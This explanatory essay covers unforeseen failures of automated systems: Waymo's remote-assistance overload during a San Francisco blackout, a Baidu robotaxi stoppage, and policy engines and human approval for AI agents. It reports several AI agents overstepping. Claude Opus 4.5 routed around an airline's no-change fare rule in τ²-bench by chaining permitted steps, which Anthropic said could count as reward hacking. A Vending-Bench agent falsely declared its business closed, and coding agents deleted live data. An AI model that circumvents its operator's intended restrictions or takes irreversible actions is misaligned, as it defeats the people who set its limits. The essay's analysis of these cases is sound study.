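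The best evidence of the effect on the city is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. It lists 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a bus or tram for 41. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. SFMTA thinks its count of incidents is too low because staff were too busy to record them all.

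Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The cars had stopped taking new passengers, but those already on the street still had to reach a depot or a parking space, and many presumably had to pass more dark signals on the way.

### What the figure of 70 operators counts

News reports after the hearing often mentioned 70 remote operators, and KQED wrote that Waymo "employs" 70. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes roughly 300 employees working 40-hour weeks. The fleet then had 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each person on duty. These figures are for February, not the evening of the blackout.

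It also includes the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and emergency services. Only this team, based in the United States, could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. So fewer than 70 people could move the cars that San Francisco's firefighters were calling about.

Whether 70 is enough also depends on how often the cars request help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often this happens, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Any outside calculation therefore has to assume a rate.

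### When one event makes every car doubt at once

A common-cause failure is what engineers call a single event disabling several things they expected to fail separately. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000. If both are in the same basement and floods cause most of the failures, the chance is closer to one in a hundred, and the second generator adds little protection.

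Remote confirmation depends on the same kind of independence. In an illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, and 70 operators each handle one request per minute. The fleet averages 10 requests per minute. If the requests are independent, a minute with 40 requests would happen less than once in a million years, so 70 operators would seem like far more than the fleet needs.

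If a blackout raises each car's chance of asking for human confirmation to 10%, 100 requests arrive each minute. The operators clear 70, so the queue grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 900 ÷ 70, or about 13 minutes, to reach the front.

This simple version exaggerates the queue's growth, because a waiting car does not send further requests. If n cars are waiting for an answer, the others send 0.1 × (1,000 − n) requests a minute. The queue stops growing when that equals 70, at n = 300. Each car then gets its answer after 300 ÷ 70, or about 4.3 minutes. The queue levels off only because 300 cars are standing still, many of them at junctions. The table varies the assumptions, and its counts of waiting cars include those an operator is dealing with.

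| Illustrative case | Cars awaiting an answer | Time until the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 10 | 1 minute |
| Blackout | 300 | 4.3 minutes |
| Blackout, and each request takes an operator 2 minutes | 650 | 18.6 minutes |
| Blackout, with 140 operators | 91 | 1 minute |
| Blackout, but cars ask half as often | 48 | 1 minute |

The third row is the most worrying because judging a junction full of confused drivers may well take longer than judging an ordinary one, and doubling the time per request makes the wait more than four times as long. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that cars can wait even longer than the shortage of staff would explain if a company has no good method for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed its capacity. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the second car in such a line doesn't help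 until someone clears the first, which is easy to miss if the system handles every car separately.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender had studied queues like this in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019), where they calculated how many remote staff a driverless fleet needs when requests arrive in large batches. In their model, each batch comes from a single car that sends many possible scenarios for checking at once, but they mention that disasters produce batches too. They found remote staff substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car, since one person can help many cars. But a safety driver has only one car to deal with, however many others are in trouble. Waymo can share its operators for the same reason that Knight's businesses could pool their risks, and it loses that advantage when many cars need help at once, as an insurer does when all its customers live on one flood plain. The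 staffing method also requires an estimate of how large the batches tend to be, and a record of small outages is little help in estimating the effect of a blackout across a third of the city.

The blackout also affected the backups. According to SFCTA, Waymo said its first-responder hotline was slow to answer because of the surge in requests from its cars, so reporting a stuck car took longer as more cars got stuck. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day and the fire department 58% more, though most of these calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. Any system that relies on people to approve steps it is unsure of, including a software agent, has the same limit, because people can answer only so many requests at once.

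### Asking less often

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests for human confirmation. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars that then reach dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the illustrative fleet, halving the requests worked as well as doubling the staff, and it is presumably much cheaper.

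In effect, the check now fails open during a declared blackout, since the car proceeds on its own judgement. Waymo had added the check early on, out of what it calls an abundance of caution, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage without it. Human confirmation can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that passed a school bus showing its stop sign after a remote assistant had given the car wrong information. Still, the cars presumably request confirmation at the harder junctions, where they will now proceed without it. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the staff used to answer "no", which outsiders don't know.

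Waymo also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that it can react sooner. The alert is sensible for another blackout, but one based on the total number of unanswered requests would cover more situations, such as a surge in requests about floodwater.

At the hearing, Waymo's incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED the next day that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

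### Thirty seconds to answer

California passed a law on part of the problem in September 2024, before the blackout. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) says the law requires an emergency phone line and a voice link in each car, through which first responders can reach a remote human within 30 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted detailed rules in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

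The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists further duties. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of the message. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and these reports could eventually supply some of the figures that Waymo withheld after the blackout.

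The 30-second rule would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call, but it limits only the time until somebody answers. A fire department official told the hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a car even when firefighters reach them. The rule also covers only calls from first responders, not the cars' own requests for help, which is where the December queue began. A company could comply by moving staff from the cars' requests to the phones, which would leave more cars stuck. I think requiring companies to show what happens when most of a fleet requests help within the same few minutes would address the problem more directly.

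### Was the blackout an unknown unknown?

In its filing, Waymo calls the blackout "a novel challenge", although dark traffic lights and power cuts were both already known. The cars had a rule for dark lights, and Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts.

Outsiders had also described the overload in advance. In a paper that Smart Cities Dive dates to 14 October 2025, nine weeks before the blackout, Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had called for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. An earlier failure of the hotline was a more direct warning. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

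Waymo may not have known how large an outage its staff could handle. This was a known unknown that Waymo could have estimated fairly easily. It could have multiplied the rate of requests per dark signal in the smaller outages by the number of signals in a third of the city, then compared the result with the number of people on duty. Waymo has not said publicly whether anybody made that calculation. If nobody did, the overload may have been an unknown unknown to the company, but one it could have removed with data it already had.

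Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". According to Fortune, he said it appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars, since Waymo could not help so many of them at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. This is mostly convincing, but Waymo's engineers had also decided that a car needing confirmation should wait where it was, however long the answer took. Smith argues that if a system simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it may belong in a lower category of automation, in which the car still depends on a person to take over. On that view, the design of the cars was also at fault, and more operators would only have hidden the problem.

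Koopman worries more about an earthquake, when robotaxis would block roads that rescuers need. He told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle one, in a report carried by Insurance Journal as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The engineering professor Missy Cummings wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. SFMTA writes that disasters "will happen" whether companies call them edge cases or novel challenges.

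An earthquake would produce the same queue and would probably make it harder to clear. Waymo's blackout marker helps with dark signals, but not with rubble or a broken water main. The remote link could also fail, and then extra operators would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out cellular networks, and Smith points out that a complete loss of wireless service would have left the cars with no remote help.

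### Mass stoppages since

Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by the search company Baidu stopped on main roads. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published a hundred days later, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped. It attributes the stoppage to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' "minimal risk" procedure and made them halt where they were. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

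Police made a preliminary finding of a system fault. When FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the service had partly resumed, Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs. If the loss of contact was the cause, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable for one car with a broken radio, but it is much more dangerous when scores of cars do it at once on fast roads. A draft Chinese national standard, submitted for approval in June 2026, would require cars to cope using their own systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

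Waymo has had two smaller episodes in San Francisco, each with a different cause. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026) reports that in one, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of cars near the Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing. A blackout marker or more remote staff would not have recharged the cars that ran out of power.

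Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026, and several Waymos got stuck and caused traffic jams. This time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Having fewer cars on the road limits the harm from any event that stops them all. But Waymo could reduce its fleet in advance only because it had a forecast, which it would not have before an earthquake.

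## An airline service agent and a gap in its rules

When Waymo's cars were unsure at a dark junction, they stopped and asked a human. In November 2025, a language model in a simulated airline call centre instead found its own way around a restriction. Its instructions did not allow customers to change a cheap ticket, and the people who wrote the test expected it to refuse. The model found two permitted steps that together produced the change. This case is much milder than the crashes, since only a simulated airline's fare rules were at stake. But it shows an unanticipated action path very clearly, because each step was allowed and the model wrote down how it found the path.

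### The test and the missing refusal

Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra for customer-service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the airline part as having 50 tasks and a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy and 12 tools, six that read the database and six that change it. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see.

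The airline tasks come from an earlier benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). Its designers wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's script allow only one outcome. When a conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches that outcome and that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires. The run scores one if both checks pass and zero otherwise. This method is quick and objective, and it lets the agent word its replies freely. But it also works as a catch-all, because it counts every other final state as a failure, including good solutions that the designers missed.

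Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task in which a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, wants to fly two days later. The airline's policy does not allow changes to basic economy flights, but it includes the rule that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". In its published reasoning, the model first accepts that it cannot modify the flights. It then works out that the policy allows it to upgrade the customer to economy and afterwards change the flights, since economy flights can be modified. The customer would pay more but get the new dates. The grading program marked the run as a failure.

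Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, describes some runs in which the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". When it used the upgrade route, the model could also downgrade the ticket to the original cabin afterwards. Nobody had instructed the model to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted across several training checkpoints. When one simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks empathy for customers in difficulty drove the behaviour.

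The policy's fallback was to refuse any request it did not allow. The customer's request would have triggered a refusal, but the model replaced it with two smaller requests, neither of which did.

### Who was right?

Anthropic described the solution in two rather different ways. In the announcement, it called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but conceded that in other contexts such a path could count as reward hacking, which means gaming an objective in a way its designers did not intend. In the system card, it described a path to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent", and a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. An announcement is partly an advertisement, so the system card is probably the better guide to what the company's researchers thought.

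The argument for the graders is that a ban on changing cheap tickets serves little purpose if the airline's own agent helps every customer get around it. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration of rule-enforcing software, includes a similar task in which a customer wants to change the date for a difficult personal reason. The agent is also supposed to leave that ticket unchanged.

The policy's wording supports the model's reading, and other people have read it the same way. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the original airline tasks and corrected the answers. For one task, it summarises the policy as requiring a basic economy ticket to be upgraded to economy before it is changed. That may not be the task Opus 4.5 failed, so the audit does not settle whether the model was marked correctly. Yao and colleagues, who wrote the test, also accepted a workaround that they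 had thought of themselves. In their main example, a customer cannot change a basic economy ticket but booked it less than 24 hours ago, so the right answer is for the agent to offer to cancel it and book another.

Real travellers know about the upgrade route. NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin* advises that upgrading a basic economy ticket can sometimes get around a change fee or a partial refund. American Airlines' *Basic Economy* says such tickets generally can't be changed, yet the airline offers same-day flight changes on all fares. This suggests that the route was an unknown unknown only to the people who wrote the test, and that an experienced ticket agent could have told them about it, though it doesn't establish what the imaginary airline wanted.

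Upgrading a ticket to change the flight is easy to defend if the model doesn't downgrade the ticket afterwards. Suppose basic economy costs $150 and economy $200. A customer who upgrades and then changes the flight has paid $50 for flexibility, the same as any economy passenger, and many airlines would be happy with that. If the model then moves the customer back to basic economy and the airline refunds the $50, the customer has changed a non-changeable ticket for nothing, which makes the fare rule pointless. The grading program gives both cases a zero.

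The answer key was unreliable in other ways. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped scores at roughly 70%. Anthropic corrected the tasks it thought faulty, including those with loopholes, and tested its models on the original and corrected versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
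| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

(A footnote in the same document gives 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks.) The newer model gained the equivalent of about nine tasks out of 50, but Anthropic fixed several kinds of error at once, so these figures don't show how many of the nine involved loopholes. The simulated customers add more noise. Barres and colleagues had people check 100 airline conversations and found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47, including 13 where the mistake made the task impossible. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models, and it has submitted its corrections to the benchmark's creators.

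On balance, the zero was unfair as a mark for following the written policy. But the model had no evidence that the airline would accept its solution, and it could have passed the customer to a human agent instead of guessing. According to Cuadron and colleagues' summary, the policy discouraged such transfers by telling agents to avoid unnecessary ones.

### Why written rules run out

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of such gaps in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but its words do not settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this "open texture", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, and gave two reasons for it. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in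 cases they haven't considered. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have weighed that quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. If so, the question of what the council "really intended" has no answer.

The same may be true of the airline. "Basic economy" could refer to a reservation's current cabin or to the fare the customer originally bought. These are normally the same, but they differ when an agent upgrades a ticket and changes its flights a minute later. The policy's writers had probably never chosen between the two meanings because they had not imagined that sequence. Hart thought that a judge who faces such a case must choose, weighing the interests involved. A judge has the authority to do this, but the airline's policy did not give the software that authority.

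After Hart used the park example in an essay, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose some residents want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was written to keep it out. If Fuller is right, nobody can apply a rule sensibly without some idea of its purpose, so a policy that gives an agent only prohibitions leaves out the purposes it needs to apply them.

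Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not say what the parties must do in every circumstance. The parties may not foresee a circumstance, may find it too expensive to write a clause for it, or may know that no court could check whether it had occurred. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to such a contract. A robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room has no reason to avoid a vase if the designers forgot to mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though no employment contract mentions vases either, because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can also use law and custom to fill gaps.

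Language models have learned many social norms from their training text, so they are better placed than the box-carrying robot to handle a gap in the rules. But those norms support both sides of this dispute. Employees are expected to help a bereaved customer where possible, but also not to help customers get for free what their employer sells. A model can learn both norms and still have no instruction on which matters more.

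### Two ways to close a rule book

Rule-writers can add one closing rule that decides every case they left out. The rule can be either "what is not forbidden is allowed" or "what is not allowed is forbidden". English law roughly applies the first to private citizens and the second to public bodies. The choice is similar to choosing whether software fails open or fails closed, although here no software has failed. Either rule makes the policy formally complete, but the result in the airline case depends on whether the airline applies the rule to each step or to the whole sequence of steps.

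| Closing rule | Applied to | Upgrade, then change the flight | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is not forbidden is allowed | Steps or paths | Allowed | The airline bears the loss from every gap |
| What is not allowed is forbidden | Steps | Allowed, because the policy permits each step | The agent refuses harmless steps that nobody listed, and still finds the loophole |
| What is not allowed is forbidden | Paths | Refused | The agent refuses every useful combination that nobody listed |

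The lenient rule is reasonable for human customers because few of them study fare conditions, and those who find a gap use it once. An agent that finds a gap can offer it to everyone who asks. If 200 customers a day wanted to change their tickets and using the downgrade saved each of them $50, the airline would lose $10,000 a day until somebody noticed.

Even the strict closing rule in the second row, which looks like the cautious choice, would not have stopped Opus 4.5, because the policy expressly allowed both steps. To stop it with a closing rule, the airline would have to forbid every sequence of steps that nobody had approved, and 12 tools allow 248,832 sequences of just five steps.

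The benchmark's answer key illustrates the harm such strictness can do, since it rejected any outcome that was not listed. Cuadron and colleagues found an airline task in which the key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected an equally valid one with three free bags. In a shop task, the key accepted "no longer needed" as the reason for cancelling an order but not "ordered by mistake", although the policy permitted either. Agents lost points for good service as a result, and the same strictness in a real call centre would mean turning away customers whose requests broke no rule.

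An airline can also forbid an outcome instead of a method. Anthropic reports that the model stopped seeking loopholes once the policy included an explanation that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not only direct ones. The system card gives no figures for this test, but the result is encouraging because one sentence covered routes that nobody had to list. The policy's writers still had to know which outcome to prevent, and they learned that by watching the model reach it. Taken literally, the broader wording would also forbid cancelling a ticket within 24 hours and booking another, which Yao and colleagues gave as the correct answer.

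### Scoring each step in the light of the path

Since each step looks innocent by itself, another remedy is to judge it together with the steps before it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose separate software, a policy engine, that intercepts every step before the agent takes it. The engine applies each rule j as a function:

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

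Here A identifies the agent, P is its path so far, s* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share. The function returns the probability that the step would break rule j. It must give the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

Ordinary access control checks only who the agent is and what type of step it proposes, so it can't stop an office agent that may read files and send mail from emailing passwords to a customer. A path-based rule can prevent this. One that Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracks the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If that data was level 4 on a scale of 5, any attempt to send something outside the organisation scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The same email would score zero if the agent had read nothing sensitive.

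The engine then combines the scores of all the rules:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

Each factor 1 − πⱼ is the probability that the step complies with rule j. Multiplying these factors gives the probability that it complies with every rule, so v is the probability that it breaks at least one. If πⱼ is 0.1 for one rule and 0.2 for another, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Depending on v, the engine lets the step through, pauses the agent to add a hint or ask a person, or blocks the step. Blocking ends the task in a failure state, which is the fallback in this design. Blocking every step would prevent all violations but also all useful work, so Kaptein and colleagues want organisations to get as much value as possible from completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violations within a fixed budget.

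The combined score has an awkward property. Suppose 20 rules each give a step a score of only 0.03. Then

v = 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46,

so the engine could block a step that no single rule considers suspicious. With 50 such rules v would be about 0.78. Kaptein and colleagues write at one point that the score does not grow artificially with the number of rules, but they later list this growth as an open problem, and the example bears out the later statement.

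The formula also treats the rules as independent. If the same feature of a step, such as an outside email address, triggers all 20 rules, the true probability of a violation could be as low as 0.03. If no two rules can be broken together, it is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. An organisation would need records of real violations to know where in that range its own probability falls, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that such records do not yet exist at the scale needed. Their paper contains no experiments. The engine it describes comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the three authors work, and its scores currently measure how serious a concern is, not how probable a violation is.

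Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, avoid the accumulation by using verdicts instead of probabilities. Their software checks the agent's permissions, a rule file signed by its owner, and a description of what the action does on the website. Each check gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest one applies, so permits never accumulate into a stricter verdict. The failure they want to prevent is an authorised action that lies outside the owner's intent, which fits the airline case if the airline wanted a refusal. But the software has access only to the rules the owner wrote down, so it cannot enforce an intent that was never put in the file.

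Path-based rules have the same limit. An airline could easily write one that gives a flight change a score of 1 if the agent upgraded the same ticket from basic economy earlier in the path. That rule would have stopped Opus 4.5's upgrade route, but someone has to know about the route before they can write the rule. Cancelling and rebooking would need a second rule. A customer who upgrades today and calls back tomorrow to change the flight starts a new path, so the first rule would not catch the change unless the engine had stored the upgrade in the shared record.

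Kaptein and colleagues add that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. If the engine blocks only the flight change and lets the agent continue, the agent still has an unhappy customer and 12 tools, and it may next try to cancel the ticket. Ending the whole task prevents this, but the customer may start another one. The design also assumes that agents do not plan around the engine, an assumption its designers call fragile. Opus 4.5 searched a set of rules for a permitted way to reach a result that the rules seemed to exclude, though it did not try to evade any monitor. An agent that could see its own scores might search for steps that stay just under the threshold.

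Path-based rules are most useful against dangerous combinations of steps that people already know about, such as reading secrets and then sending mail. If nobody has thought of a combination, the engine has no rule for it and lets each step through.

### Asking a person to approve

The engine's middle option, pausing to ask a person, can work even if nobody listed the combination in advance, because the person may recognise that something is wrong. The difficulty is asking rarely enough that people still pay attention. Cuadron and colleagues tested a system that asks for confirmation only before steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking. These made up 14% to 18% of all steps, and mistakes in them caused most of the harm. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled the airline tasks, each extra or missing step of this kind was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% lower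 odds for steps that only looked something up.

On corrected airline tasks, asking for confirmation raised the success rate of the Chinese model Qwen3-Thinking from 58% to 68.7%. Reminding the model of the relevant rules before each such step raised it further, to 78.7%. The full system also raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the airline tasks from 72.1% to 80.3%, but on the corrected shop tasks the model's rate fell slightly, from 82.3% to 81%.

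However, the simulated customer confirmed each step. A customer can catch a wrong date or credit card, but has no reason to object to a loophole that favours them. To protect its fare rules, the airline would have to ask its own staff to approve steps. An airline with 10,000 conversations a day, each 15 steps long, would face 22,500 approvals a day if 15% of the steps needed one. At 30 seconds each, that is about 190 hours of work, or two dozen people on eight-hour shifts. If a storm cancelled flights, most of the requests would arrive at once, as they did for Waymo's staff during the blackout.

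Thirty seconds may not be enough, either. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who is given a lot of context and little time may approve almost anything, and that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead up to the one that needs approval. In the airline case, a reviewer who saw only the last step would see an ordinary flight change on an economy ticket, which the policy allows. The reviewer would also need to see the upgrade made a minute earlier. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that the important decisions are when to ask and what to show the reviewer, and they want the policy engine to make both. That brings back the original difficulty, because the engine would need a rule for recognizing that this flight change is worth asking about. Asking before every change to the database avoids the need for such a rule, but it takes those 190 hours.

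### Giving the model the reasons

The remaining remedy is to tell the model why the rules exist and rely on its judgement in cases they don't cover. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation, and it tries to explain the rules it does set. In one of its examples, an airline's instructions forbid Claude to discuss the weather. Claude should reason as a sensible new employee would, assume that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays, and comply. More generally, Claude should follow a business's restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one. Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary does not apply to a case, and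 to prefer reporting that it cannot do a task to subverting such a boundary.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, contains more detailed rules and ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own come first, then those of the business that builds a product, then those of the user. Under the Spec, models should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. The ranking would put the airline above its customer, which helps determine whose interests count, but the model still has to work out what the airline would want.

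A stated reason could do that. The table compares two reasons that an airline might give for its ban on changing basic economy tickets.

| What the customer asks for | "Customers who want flexibility should pay for it" | "We need these seats to stay as booked" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upgrade, then change the flight | Allow | Refuse |
| Upgrade, change the flight, then downgrade for a refund | Refuse | Refuse |
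| Cancel within 24 hours and book again | Allow, as the policy makes this exception | Allow, as the policy makes this exception |

One sentence explaining the policy's purpose decides the first two cases even if nobody foresaw them, whereas path-based rules would need a separate pattern for each. Anthropic's test of clearer policy wording partly supports this, since the model stopped using the loopholes once it was told the policy's purpose. The explanation also takes little effort to write. Its main weakness is the one Hart identified, since an airline may have no settled reason for its policy, or several that conflict.

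A more common objection is that judgement is harder to predict and check than a rule. The same model can handle the same request differently on different days. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an airline still has to justify refusing one customer a new flight when another with the same ticket got one. An auditor can rerun a decision made by a fixed rule and get the same result. If a model made the decision, the auditor can read its written reasoning, which was very informative in this case but may not include everything that influenced the answer.

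Customers can also exploit an agent's judgement. In two of the tasks in SASY's demonstration, customers lie, one about when they booked and the other about having insurance. The agent can catch both lies by checking the reservation, but it can't check a story about a death in the family that way. If agents bend the rules for distressed customers, some customers will fake distress, and honest customers who simply ask for a new date will get worse service.

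In the airline case, Opus 4.5 used its judgement to fill a gap in the policy. The model came out two months before Anthropic published the constitution, so its behaviour does not test that text. It had some understanding of what the customer and the airline might want, and it decided in favour of the customer it was talking to. It knew the airline only through its written rules. A human employee might have done the same, but would probably have had a supervisor to ask, and would have known that the airline could discipline them for guessing wrong.

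Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that relying on a model's judgement makes its behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone create weapons capable of mass casualties, for cases in which a mistake would be too severe. An airline could similarly set a fixed limit on refunds but explain its fare rules and leave date changes to the model's judgement, because the loss from a wrong booking is small and staff can usually correct it. This division works less well for an agent that can delete a company's data, because one wrong judgement may be impossible to undo.

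## Software agents that carry on after an error

In two well-documented cases, a coding agent ran into a minor problem and improvised a response that deleted a company's live data. A conventional program would have stopped or run a response that a programmer had chosen in advance.

### An error as one more observation

Suppose a nightly script copies a company's files to a backup disk, and one night the disk is full. If a programmer has written a handler for this error, the handler runs and perhaps emails the administrator. Otherwise the script stops. Either response may be poor, as Cloudflare's outage showed, but somebody chose it before the script ran, and anyone can read it in the code.

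An agent built on a language model has no such fixed response. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools, based on its task and earlier rounds. A tool is a command that the surrounding software carries out, such as reading a file or sending an email.

```
      task + history so far
               ↓
   model chooses the next action  ←───────┐
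               ↓                          │
   software carries out the action        │
               ↓                          │
   result or error joins the history ─────┘
               (after an error, an unforeseen
                path can begin on this arrow)
```

In symbols, with M for the model, g for the task, hₜ for the history at step t, aₜ for the action and oₜ for its result:

aₜ = M(g, hₜ)
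hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

An error message is one possible value of the observation oₜ. "Disk full" enters the history in the same way as "14 files copied", and the model chooses its next action based on that history. It might report the problem, compress the files, or complete the task by deleting old backups to make room, even though that would defeat the task's purpose.

Nothing in this loop ends the run after an error. Designers who want the agent to stop have to add a stopping rule outside the model, such as a limit on the number of actions. Most don't want it to stop at every error, because small ones, such as a misspelt file name, are common in programming, and an agent that stopped at each one would finish very little. But the same process that corrects a file name also produces the response to a missing database. The error is easy to detect in both cases, but nobody can check in advance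 whether the response will be harmless.

### Closing a business that could not close

Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods from suppliers by email, and told a second agent to put them in the machine. A run could last up to 2,000 messages and ended early only if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

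Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the nine models, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its shortest run failed after a trivial error. The agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, so the second agent reported that the goods were missing. Several models made this mistake, usually because they took the expected delivery date in the supplier's email as proof that the goods were there, when the delivery could come later the same day. Checking the inventory again later would have solved the problem.

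The agent instead searched for a support team that did not exist and sent an urgent email to an "executive team". It wrongly assumed that ten days without a sale would end the business, then announced by email that the business had closed. The simulation had no closed state and the agent had no tool for closing the business, so the daily fee continued. The agent treated the fee as theft and addressed a report to the FBI. Soon afterwards, by its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

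Most of these steps follow sensibly from the one before. If a business really has closed, further charges to its account are suspicious. The mistake came at the start, and each round then added more text based on it to the history.

The benchmark's fallback for a model that stopped calling tools was a fixed reminder to continue its mission by using them. In one run, the software was still sending this reminder at message 1,075, long after the model had written that no mission could continue. In the worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini, the model kept writing in ordinary text that it would advance to the next day, instead of calling the tool in the required format. The reminder did not mention the format, and the model made no valid call for about 1,300 messages. Because the same reminder had to suit every reply without a tool call, it could not include a correction for any particular one.

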